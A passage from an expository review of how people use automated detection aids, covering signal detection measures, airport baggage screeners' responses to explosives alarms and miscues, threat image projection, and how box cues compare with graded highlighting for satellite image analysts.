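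An analyst who took the alarms into account but treated images without an alarm as if there were no detector would find one more vehicle and raise about 34 more false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is 16 times as bad as a false alarm should not want that result.

So uncued misses don't show that someone is misusing a detector. The test is how well the person and the detector do together, compared with how well they could have done. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a minimum for an ideal user, whose d' is never lower than that of the person or the software alone. In the searches for eight possible masses by Kunar and colleagues, the people who saw boxes seem to have fallen below that minimum, since their d' was lower than that of a separate group who searched without boxes.

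When the aid marks nothing on an image, a perfect reasoner changes only their criterion, and their d' remains 2.3. The mammogram readers in the 2004 study, by contrast, seemed to become worse at telling unmarked cancers from healthy tissue. But the calculation assumes that the analyst sees each image equally well. An analyst with limited time might sensibly spend less of it on unmarked images. Their d' on those images would fall, though that could be worthwhile if they used the time saved to find enough targets elsewhere.

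### The most a team can achieve

Researchers rarely know what a miss costs, so they usually compare d'. For two sources that each give a graded score, Meyer and Kuchar cite this upper limit:

(team's d')² = (person's d')² + (detector's d')²

A team reaches the limit by weighting each of the two scores by its source's d' and adding them. The distance between the peaks of the two bell curves is then the sum of the squared d' values, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the team's d', which is also the square root of the sum.

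The analyst's d' is 2.3 and the detector's is 2.1. Their squares, 5.3 and 4.4, add up to 9.7, so the best possible d' for the team is the square root of 9.7, or 3.1.

This limit assumes normal curves of equal width, correct weights, and errors that are independent given whether a target is present. It also assumes that the detector shows its score. A plain mark doesn't show whether the score was just over the threshold or far above it. The perfect reasoner in the table sees only marks and has a d' of 2.9.

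The most doubtful assumption is that the analyst's and detector's scores are independent, since people and detectors tend to miss the same targets. If the scores were correlated at 0.5, the limit for the two combined would fall from 3.1 to about 2.6, even with graded scores and perfect weights.

The possible gain also depends on how closely the person and the aid match in sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person with a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally good yes-or-no aid, but only 1.08 with an aid whose d' is 0.5. With an aid whose d' is 2, the two together can reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

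Small mistakes in how people weight the alarm against their own judgement can easily cancel gains of that size. People who trust a weak aid too much do worse than they would alone, but they would lose very little by ignoring it. With a strong aid, the danger is that they overrule it too often.

### How far short people fall

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with that of several methods for combining two judgements. In three experiments, 113 people decided whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange. The more common colour made up only 52% of an image on average. For some images, an aid with a d' of 3 displayed its answer first. People knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was correct.

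With orange counted as the target, the hit rate rose from about 82% without the aid to 90% with it, and the false alarm rate fell from about 14% to 9%. The average gain in d' was 0.54. Ideal use of the aid's yes-or-no outputs would have added another 0.69, so people achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

The table gives the d' that each strategy would have produced, minus the d' that people reached.

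| Strategy | Predicted d' minus actual d' |
|---|---|
| Average both graded scores, with the best weights | +1.00 |
| Average both graded scores, with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion by the ideal amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Always go with whichever of the two is better | +0.29 |
| Defer to the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
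| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

Most people could have done better by copying the aid. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this made no clear difference.

People's sensitivity (d') was closest to that of someone who defers to the aid 93% of the time, but they evidently weren't using that strategy, because their answers followed the aid's verdicts much less closely than it would require. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. One is that people shifted their criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. The other is that when people disagreed with the aid, they deferred at random, each at their own rate, which could be anywhere from never to always.

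Bartlett and McCarley prefer the half-sized shift because they find it hard to believe that people share no common tendency. Researchers could test the two explanations by varying how clear the images are. Someone who shifts a criterion overrules the aid more often when sure of their own answer, whereas someone who defers at random overrules it equally often however sure they are.

That difference affects how useful a person is as a check on a detector. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that weighing an aid's advice case by case helps only if users can tell when the aid, or their own unaided judgement, is likely to be wrong. Otherwise they would do better to always accept the advice or always ignore it.

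People did worse in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) had people look for a knife in colour X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was again right 93% of the time. Performance was closest to the coin toss, the least efficient of the strategies compared. This held across three experiments that varied when the aid gave its verdict, how certain people were about what the target would look like, and how common targets were.

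If the analyst in the vehicle example settled disagreements with the detector by tossing a coin, the hit rate would be 78% and the false-alarm rate 7.5%. These rates give a d' of 2.2, slightly lower than the analyst's 2.3 alone.

Part of the problem in the baggage task may be that the aid gave its result in words, without showing where the knife was. Someone who reads that there is a knife and then can't find one has little basis for judging whether the aid is right. Meyer and Kuchar describe an older experiment in which people looked for a longer line among 16 lines. Cues helped only if they showed which group the line was in.

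### Better aids, less efficient use

People seem to make the poorest use of an aid when it could help them most. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task among 127 people. They always fell short of ideal performance, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In those conditions, they apparently either relied on the aid more, but not nearly enough, or didn't adjust at all.

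*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found clear benefits from aids on difficult shape-sorting tasks. Both results can be true, because a difficult task leaves more room for an aid to help. A person may gain more from the aid than they would on an easy task and still miss a larger share of the possible gain.

People look more efficient with poor aids than with good ones. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that people came closer to the ideal as reliability fell only because it is best to ignore a nearly useless aid. For someone with a d' of 2.2 who sees as many targets as non-targets, a verdict from a 60% reliable aid should shift the criterion by only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about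 1.4 for a 96% reliable aid.

People may also give a useless aid some weight. In experiments that Meyer and Kuchar summarise, participants kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the true state of the system. People generally adjust too little to the quality of the advice, so they underuse good aids and overuse worthless ones.

Almost all of this evidence comes from students or other people without professional training in the task. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners detected prohibited items much better than novices did, and an aid improved the novices' detection but not the screeners'. The difference in the aid's effect on the two groups was just short of statistically significant, so we can't safely conclude that professionals gain less.

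### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that no target is present. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that mark a real target, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of images without an alarm that contain no target.

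Researchers often measure compliance and reliance as rates of agreement with the aid. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues define compliance as the share of alarms after which a person reports a target, and reliance as the share of cases without an alarm in which a person reports no target. These rates can mislead because people often agree with an aid without using its advice.

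In the vehicle example, an analyst who ignored the detector would say yes to 15% of the alarms (compliance) and no after 95% of the silences (reliance). The perfect reasoner's rates would be 33% and 99%. A reliance of 95% would therefore not show heavy dependence on the detector, and a compliance of 33% would not show distrust of it.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) avoid this problem by first measuring each person's criterion without an aid. Compliance is how far the criterion drops after an alarm, and reliance is how far it rises when the aid gives no alarm, so someone who ignores the aid scores zero on both.

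### When most alarms are false

People who experience many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, describes it as a loss of compliance that depends on positive predictive value (PPV).

Some loss of compliance is correct. In the vehicle example, the perfect reasoner looks at the images and rejects about 77 of the 114 alarms, and only one of the rejected alarms was real. Someone counting rejected alarms might mistake this for inattention.

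The harm from ignoring an alarm depends on whether the analyst still examines the image. If they look at each marked image as carefully as an unmarked one but give the alarm no weight, they find 12 of the 16 marked vehicles instead of 15. If they dismiss alarms without looking, they find none of the 16. Logged yes-or-no answers don't always show whether an analyst looked carefully before rejecting an alarm, though response times or eye movements might.

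Bartlett and McCarley note that when people can't check the evidence behind an alarm, they tend to follow the aid about as often as it is right. With a PPV of 14%, they would act on about one alarm in seven and ignore most of the real ones. Analysts can usually check the image, if they still think it is worth the time.

People's trust in an aid also depends on how obvious its errors are. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an aid missed targets that people found easy to see, and people then trusted themselves over the aid even in complex cases where it was right. A detector that marks an obvious roof as a truck might lose an analyst's trust in the same way, even if it is good at finding trucks under trees.

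### Do false alarms and misses do separate harm?

If people responded ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. A designer could then set the detector's threshold according to which kind of trust mattered more. Researchers disagree about whether people actually keep the two separate.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had people fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch gauges for system failures, with an automated alarm to help with the gauges. More misses by the alarm affected only reliance. More false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance, though the evidence for the effect on reliance was weak.

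In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eye movements and judged the results consistent with two separate behaviours. But false alarms also made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, as one would expect if they no longer trusted a silent alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) describes a stronger test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred on half of the trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one.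 The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

| Aid | d' for system failures |
|---|---|
| None | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 3.20 |
| Miss-prone | 2.61 |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.04 |

The false-alarm-prone aid made people significantly worse than having no aid. The miss-prone aid did not, although its group did do somewhat worse.

People with the false-alarm-prone aid also kept the target centred less well than people with the perfect aid, even on trials where no alarm sounded. Silence from that aid always meant no failure, so they did not need to watch the gauge until an alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage reliance as well as compliance.

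People with the false-alarm-prone aid may have kept up with the gauge to prepare for the next alarm, rather than because they doubted the aid's silence. The aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and each time they had to work out whether the alarm was real, which would have been easier if they had already been following the gauge. They agreed with the aid's silence about as often (92%) as people with the perfect aid did (93%). Each group also had only eight people.

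Rice and McCarley (2011) found the same asymmetry when people used an aid to detect targets. False alarms lowered both kinds of trust, while misses lowered only reliance. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, Rice and McCarley suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An alarm attracts attention, and the person then sees that nothing is there, but a miss can go unnoticed.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each aided image, a red signal showed an alarm or a green signal showed that there was none, and people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Changing the negative predictive value (the share of green signals that were correct) from 75% to 95% left compliance, the tendency to follow the red signal, about the same. Changing the positive predictive value (the share of red signals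 that were correct) from 75% to 95% affected both compliance and reliance, the tendency to follow the green signal. With the lower positive predictive value, people gave the green signal no weight, even though it was right 90% of the time in both groups.

The asymmetry therefore doesn't depend on misses being hidden. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them stop trusting it when it gives no alarm. They also found that people in all four groups would have done better if they had always followed the aid.

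Together, these experiments support a distinction between compliance and reliance, but not the idea that each kind of error damages only one of them. False alarms appear to cause broader distrust than misses do, at least in short laboratory sessions.

That distrust could help an analyst. Most alarms are false when targets are rare, and if this makes the analyst doubt the detector even when it marks nothing, they may keep searching the unmarked parts of an image and find targets it missed. Unreliable circles did no measurable harm in the letter searches described earlier. But the extra searching takes time, which an analyst with hundreds of images to get through may not have.

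## What happens at airports when the alarm covers only some threats?

Airport screeners search cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives, often with a detector that covers only one of these. An explosives detection system puts a red frame around any part of the X-ray image that might contain explosive material. It doesn't mark guns or knives, so every gun and knife is an uncued target.

### What the system marks

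The X-ray machine scans each bag at two energies. Before the screener sees the image, software analyses how strongly the contents weaken the beams. This depends partly on a material's effective atomic number, roughly how heavy its atoms are, which also determines its colour on the screen. Vukadinovic, Ruiz Osés and Anderson (2023) explain in *Automated detection of inorganic powders in X-ray images of airport luggage* that many explosives are organic and appear orange, while inorganic powders appear green and blend in with electronic devices. Many harmless things are organic too, and systems that detect close to 90% of explosives raise false alarms on 15% to 20% of bags. CASRA, a Zurich centre that researches airport screening and supplies training software, calls this kind of analysis material-based detection, in contrast to the shape-based detection of guns and knives.

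A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually connected by wires. Screeners can learn to recognise these parts. A bare explosive is only the charge and can look like any shapeless lump. It's still a threat, because someone could add the other parts after the checkpoint.

A bag that doesn't set off an explosives alarm is normally about as likely to contain a knife as any other bag, so a perfect reasoner with enough time would find as many knives with the system as without it. This differs from the earlier vehicle example, where the perfect reasoner misses more unmarked vehicles because a missing mark makes a vehicle less likely. If screeners find fewer knives with the system, a sensible change of criterion can't explain the loss.

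### Who judges the alarm?

Airports handle alarms in two ways. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the area framed by the alarm and decides whether the bag needs a search. With an automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm goes to secondary search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports that most countries use the automated decision. Others let the screener decide, because a system with a 20% false-alarm rate would send one in five harmless bags to secondary search. Computer simulations suggest that checkpoints could search about 5% of bags without extra staff.

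Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested on-screen judgement in 2020 with 122 professional screeners and three simulated systems. The third system was the same as the first, but it was switched on for only a quarter of the bags.

| Simulated system | Explosives marked | False-alarm rate | PPV | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
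| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right. This would have been ideal if they had followed only the true ones, but with the 86% system they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They followed true alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. But alarms on bare explosives were hard for them to judge, because the software responds to a property of the material and the screener sees only a lump that could be food.

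Alarms at a real checkpoint are less likely to be right than they were in this study. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of checkpoint images contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for testing. At that prevalence, the 86% system would have a PPV of 4% to 8%. If screeners still followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, they would dismiss nearly all of them.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both procedures with having no system, using screeners from two airports. The automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms, an increase the researchers thought an airport could accept. Experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well without the system, so it improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job got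 better at detecting both.

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger found that harder images made on-screen judgement worse. They hid bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electrical devices, and analysed results from 98 screeners in three groups. One group saw the devices in trays without a detection system, another in trays with one, and the third in packed bags with one. The system marked 12 of the 16 bombs and had a false-alarm rate of 9%.

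| Screeners with the system | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms ignored | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |

Weighted by the number of marked and unmarked bombs, these rates mean that screeners found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. Searching every bag or tray with an alarm would have caught 75% of the bombs, not counting any unmarked ones that screeners found.

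Screeners who used the system found more bombs in trays than those without it. It's unclear whether the system also helped with bags, because no group searched packed bags without it. Huegli and colleagues think screeners missed unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the system. But each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, and there is no separate figure for how often people without the system found those four, some of which may have been very hard to see.

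All three studies favour sending every alarmed bag to a secondary search, at least when most alarms are false. Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Alternatively, screeners could still decide from the image but follow a fixed procedure for checking each alarm. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, think this could improve detection in checked bags when screeners use three-dimensional images.

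### Knives in bags with a false alarm

In the 2022 study, the explosives system didn't make screeners miss more guns or knives. But none of the images with a gun or knife had an alarm, so nothing drew screeners' attention to the wrong place.

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) added alarms to images of bags. They tested 112 professional screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who hadn't finished. Each screener judged 534 colour images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of the bags shown, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, so 24% of the images contained a threat.

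The simulated system marked 48 of the 64 bombs (75%) and raised 32 false alarms, a rate of 7%. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to three groups, which differed only in the position of the false alarms.

| Bags with a wrong alarm | False-alarm group | Miscue group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| With a gun | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| With a knife | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Screeners in the miscue and mixed groups found fewer knives than those in the false-alarm group, by about 8 percentage points. Miscues had no clear effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. The miscue group found about as many guns as the false-alarm group, though the mixed group found fewer. All three groups found at least 90% of the bombs, and neither response times nor false alarms on harmless bags differed significantly among the groups.

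An 8-point loss may understate the harm of a single miscue, because the hit rates cover all 32 knife bags, including those without a miscue. In the miscue group, half of the knife bags had a miscue, so if the others were unaffected, the loss on the miscued bags was about 16 points. In the mixed group, only a quarter had a miscue, so the same reasoning gives a loss of 32 points.

Oddly, half as many miscues did about as much harm. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscue group learned to look elsewhere after a wrong alarm, because for them every wrong alarm meant the bag also contained a gun or knife. That group did follow wrong alarms less often than the other two. But the mixed group may also have included slightly weaker screeners by chance, which would help explain why it found fewer guns as well.

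The alarms in both groups gave screeners a useful clue. In the mixed group, half of the wrong alarms were on bags with a gun or knife, while only 12% of all bags contained one. Anyone who noticed this would have searched the rest of a bag more carefully after dismissing an alarm, yet screeners still found fewer knives. At a checkpoint, nearly all wrong alarms are on harmless bags, so screeners would have even less reason to keep looking.

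But miscues are much less common at a checkpoint than in the experiment. If false alarms are equally likely on all bags without explosives, a system with a 7% false-alarm rate puts a miscue on 7% of knife bags. If the hit rate on those bags falls by 16 to 32 points, the overall hit rate for knives falls by only 1 to 2 points. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the overall drop would be 3 to 6 points. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when threats are rarer than in their experiment, which would raise these estimates.

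Every group in the study used a detection system, so the study can't show whether screeners would have found more or fewer knives unaided. The false-alarm group is a good baseline for the effect of moving alarms onto knife bags, but having a detector may have changed how those screeners searched every bag.

It's also unclear whether miscues made screeners stop searching early or took up time they would have spent on the rest of the bag. The similar response times fit the second explanation a little better. But they are averages over bags with and without miscues, so searches of the miscued bags could still have been shorter. Recording eye movements would help settle this.

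The same group has made two different recommendations based on the result. The 2025 paper recommends sending every alarmed bag to a secondary search, while CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. Neither was tested in the study. A general instruction to look at everything didn't protect the mammogram readers described earlier, so it may not be enough for airport screeners either.

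A miscue could help if it led to a secondary search, because a bag with a knife would get a second inspection that it would not otherwise have had. Someone would have to open the bag, since a test for explosive traces won't reveal a knife. Screeners would also still have to look for weapons in every image. If they stopped examining bags that they knew a colleague would check, they could miss more knives than before.

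### Threat image projection

Real guns and bombs are so rare at checkpoints that an airport can't measure how often its screeners miss them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the image again with the projected threat removed.

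Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport. The software had projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, giving about 1.2 million results from 728 screeners. A screener needed about 100 projected threats for a reasonably reliable score, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. At the 2.9% rate, a screener would have to check about 3,400 bags to see that many.

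The scores also predicted which screeners would do better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is reassuring, because screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

Projection also makes threats less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which screeners searched five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. Screeners detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although extra practice may have helped too.

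This form of projection records only hits and misses, so the scores can't separate skill from readiness to press the button. Kierzkowski, Kisiel and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items*, found that hit rates could also be a seriously inaccurate measure of whether an operator had correctly identified the item.

The machines in Buser's study had no automatic explosives detection, so the study doesn't show how alarms affect misses. Threat image projection could measure this if the software recorded whether each projected threat had an alarm and whether there was an alarm elsewhere on the bag. An airport of that size projects about 300,000 threats a year. If a detector missed a quarter of them, the airport would have 75,000 results on unmarked threats, from professionals doing their normal work. To estimate the harm, it would also need to show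 the same kinds of threats to some screeners working without alarms.

### Detectors for guns and knives

An obvious remedy is to have the software mark guns and knives as well. Automated prohibited items detection systems do this by recognising shapes. In April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that the European Civil Aviation Conference had certified a Smiths Detection system, after national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

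The certification covers "alarm-only screening", in which the operator looks only at images of bags that the software flags. People can search an image less carefully when it has no mark, but under alarm-only screening they don't search unmarked bags at all, so their hit rate on those bags is zero.

Suppose the software marks 90% of knives and searches find every marked knife. If screeners also look at the unmarked bags and find half of the knives in them, the checkpoint catches 95% of knives, compared with 90% under alarm-only screening. The difference is larger for items the software isn't designed to mark. A screener who looks at every image may still recognise such an item, but under alarm-only screening it goes through unless something else in the bag sets off an alarm.

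Alarm-only screening could still be better overall if it gave operators more time for difficult bags, or if the software already found more threats than they did. A good detector can make people comfortable with seeing only the bags it flags. In Zhou's simulation, the six students with a 90% reliable system tended to prefer a mode that hid the bags the system judged safe, even though this mode hid a tenth of the forbidden items.

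The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recommends teaching screeners about the risk of relying too much on the box around a suspected item. ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) also advises airports to maintain skills that staff don't use every day. Alarm-only screening makes that harder because operators get less practice at finding threats without help.

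There is little public evidence on how screeners search with these systems. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment to find out how much correct marks on guns and knives improve detection, whether a missing mark does harm, and whether screeners concentrate less when they have the system. It promised to share the results after analysing the data, but had not mentioned any in the announcements it posted by October 2026.

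### An overhead detector trained on a few classes

A detector for satellite images has a similar gap if its makers trained it only on aircraft and ships. It can't mark a missile launcher as a launcher, so an analyst can infer little from the absence of marks about whether one is there. If the detector mistakes a shed for an aircraft while a launcher stands at the other end of the airfield, the analyst is in the same position as a screener who gets an explosives alarm on a bag that contains a knife. The knife results suggest that the analyst would be more likely to miss the launcher if it is hard to see.

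Sending every marked image to a second analyst would probably help less than searching every bag that sets off an alarm. A search gives new evidence, because someone can open the bag or test it for explosives. A second analyst would have only the same satellite image, unless another image or data from a different sensor were available. But analysts may be better than screeners at judging marks. They can often see whether a marked object has wings, while an explosives alarm depends on a property of the material that is hard to judge by eye.

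Another option is to divide the search between two people. Tamaryn Menneer's team had students search X-ray images for metal weapons and explosives. In a University of Southampton (2015) announcement, Menneer suggested that checkpoints might do better with one screener for each type of threat. An imagery unit could similarly have one analyst check the aircraft and ship marks while another searches for everything else with the marks switched off.

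In overhead imagery, the equivalent of alarm-only screening would be to show analysts only the images in which the detector has marked something. They would then see a launcher only if it was in the same image as an aircraft, a ship or a false cue.

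## Does it matter how the cue is drawn?

Most of the cues described so far were boxes, circles or frames that software drew around any region that scored above a threshold. A score holds more information than a box, and a designer can choose how much of it to show.

Take a detector that scores each region of a satellite image from 0 to 1 and draws a box at 0.5 or above. Suppose it learned from equal numbers of regions with and without a vehicle, so that a score of s multiplies the odds of a vehicle by s ÷ (1 − s), and 0.5 leaves them unchanged. If each region starts with a 2% chance of containing a vehicle, three scores work out like this:

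| Score | Chance of a vehicle | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.4% | A box |
| 0.45 | 1.6% | Nothing |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | Nothing |

The regions scored 0.55 and 0.45 are almost equally likely to contain a vehicle, but only the first has a box, and the second looks as if the detector had found nothing there. The analyst also can't tell the region scored 0.45 from the one scored 0.02, although the first is about 40 times as likely to contain a vehicle.

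Other displays treat the same region differently:

| Form of cue | What the analyst sees for a score of 0.45 | What the display discards |
|---|---|---|
| Box above a threshold | Nothing | How far a score is from the threshold |
| Whole-image message | "No target" or a blank, if no other region reaches 0.5 | Strength and location |
| Stepped likelihood alarm | A middle step, such as "Possible" | Differences within a step, and location unless there is also a box |
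| Numerical score | 0.45 | Nothing, if every region has a number |
| Graded highlighting, or a heat map of target probability | A medium tint | The exact value, which is hard to read from a colour |

Showing the score as a number keeps the most information, but few people would guess that 0.45 means a 1.6% chance here. Numbers on every region would also clutter the image. The NHS readers described earlier had a score on every mark, but no group saw the same marks without scores, so that study can't show whether the numbers helped.

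### Shading instead of boxes

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared box cues to graded highlighting. People recruited online searched greyscale satellite photographs of American towns and suburbs for McDonald's restaurants.

For each point in a photograph, a neural network estimated the probability that the surrounding patch contained part of a restaurant. In the soft version, the researchers tinted the photograph red, more strongly where the smoothed probability was higher, without changing any pixel's brightness, so the details stayed visible. In the hard version, they drew a red square around each peak above 0.5. This produced 2 to 15 squares per image, with an average of six, although no image had more than one restaurant. Even in images with a restaurant, only about one square in eight was right.

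In two of the experiments, each with 90 people, two-thirds of the images contained a restaurant. One experiment let people keep clicking after a buzzer signaled an error, while the other allowed only one answer per image.

| Measure | No cues | Squares | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, repeated clicks allowed | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Time to reject an empty image, repeated clicks allowed | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
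| Restaurants found, one answer allowed | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| d', one answer allowed | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

The second experiment gives better evidence, because in the first a person could try one highlighted spot after another until the buzzer stopped. Both kinds of cue raised false alarms on empty images, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The tint's advantage over squares in d' was borderline (p = 0.057) when calculated person by person. Each person saw only 12 images with each kind of display, so the estimates were noisy. With either cue, people did better than the network alone, whose d' was 1.97 or 2.19 depending on the threshold.

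About a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5, so they had no square. People found more of these with the tint than with squares or no cues. When people could give only one answer, the tint helped whatever the network's score. The tint helps with low-scoring restaurants because even one scored 0.45 is faintly tinted.

Kneusel and Mozer expected the squares to make people miss more of the restaurants outside them, but found no sign of this. One possible reason is that most squares were wrong, as were most of the circles in the letter searches where miscues did no measurable harm. Another is that people found so few restaurants without cues that the number could not fall much further. Skilled analysts, none of whom took part in these experiments, would find more without cues, so their number could fall further.

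Shading also worked better than a two-level display in arrays of handwritten digits, where people looked for every "2". The simulated detectors were weak, with a d' of 0.75 to 1.25, and the advantage was small to moderate. In another digit task, each array had zero, one or two targets, and people decided when to stop. Shading didn't change how long they searched before rejecting an empty array, so there was no sign that it made them give up early. That task didn't include boxes for comparison.

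Kneusel and Mozer note that Cunningham and colleagues (2016) also found an advantage for graded cues, using rings around clusters of coloured dots. Each display had six clusters, and people looked for one that was redder than the others. Plain rings marked 90% of targets and 10% of other clusters. Graded rings marked every cluster, and their colour showed the strength of the detector's evidence. The graded rings gave a higher AUC. With both kinds of ring, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

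In a further experiment with the dot task, grading only the marks above the threshold and leaving everything else unmarked also gave better results than plain marks. Grading the remaining items as well added no significant benefit. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from distinguishing strong marks from weak ones, which can't help with a target below the threshold. But only a tenth of the targets in that task were below the threshold, compared with a quarter of the restaurants, so there was less to gain from shading them.

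### Announcing a target without locating it

When a cue indicates only that an image contains a target, the person still has to find it. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, compared a green circle around a possible target in luggage with a green border around the whole image. People's reliance on the cue was closer to the best policy with the circle. Making the cue more reliable improved performance with the circle but made little difference with the border. A border is hard to check because, like the earlier aid that announced a knife, it doesn't show where the target is.

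After Goh took the aids away, people who had used either one also did better than people who had never had one, especially if they had used the more reliable circle. They had looked at the targets longer with the circle than with the border, which may have helped them learn what the targets looked like.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, made a similar comparison with 140 people and X-ray images of cabin bags. Cues that showed the item's location had a clear advantage in both detection and response time. Letting people choose between no cue, a general cue and a location cue brought no benefit.

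Certified screeners had the same choice in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid used no cues, while the students tended to choose located cues. Students clicked on the target in 57% of the bags that contained one when they had the aid, compared with 42% without it. Screeners did so in 78% with the aid and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, AI annotations on chest X-rays clearly helped doctors who weren't radiologists but helped radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

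These results provide little information about uncued targets. In the study with certified screeners, the aid sometimes framed the wrong item but never missed a target, so a bag without a cue was always harmless.

A general message might still do less harm than a box in an image with a miscue. The box draws the analyst to the wrong place, while a message that there is a truck is right by accident and gives the analyst a reason to search the whole image. Testing this would require using both forms on the same miscued targets. When the detector finds nothing, neither form helps the analyst.

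### "Absent", "likely" or no message

The experiments on message wording mentioned earlier used general messages about simulated cancers. In each of the four experiments, 36 to 39 people looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. The software recommended recall for 20 of the cancers and for 90 of the 270 healthy images, so a recall message was right 18% of the time.

The recall message read "Cancer present" in two experiments and "Cancer likely" in the other two. For each wording, the remaining images had no message in one experiment and the matching negative message ("Cancer absent" or "Cancer not likely") in the other.

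A blank meant the same thing as "Cancer absent", because the software had checked every image and would have displayed a message if it had suspected a cancer. But people missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, and the gap in misses between cancers with and without a recall message was wider. "Cancer absent" apparently discourages people from reporting a cancer more than a blank does. A satellite display should probably leave an image blank rather than add "no vehicles detected".

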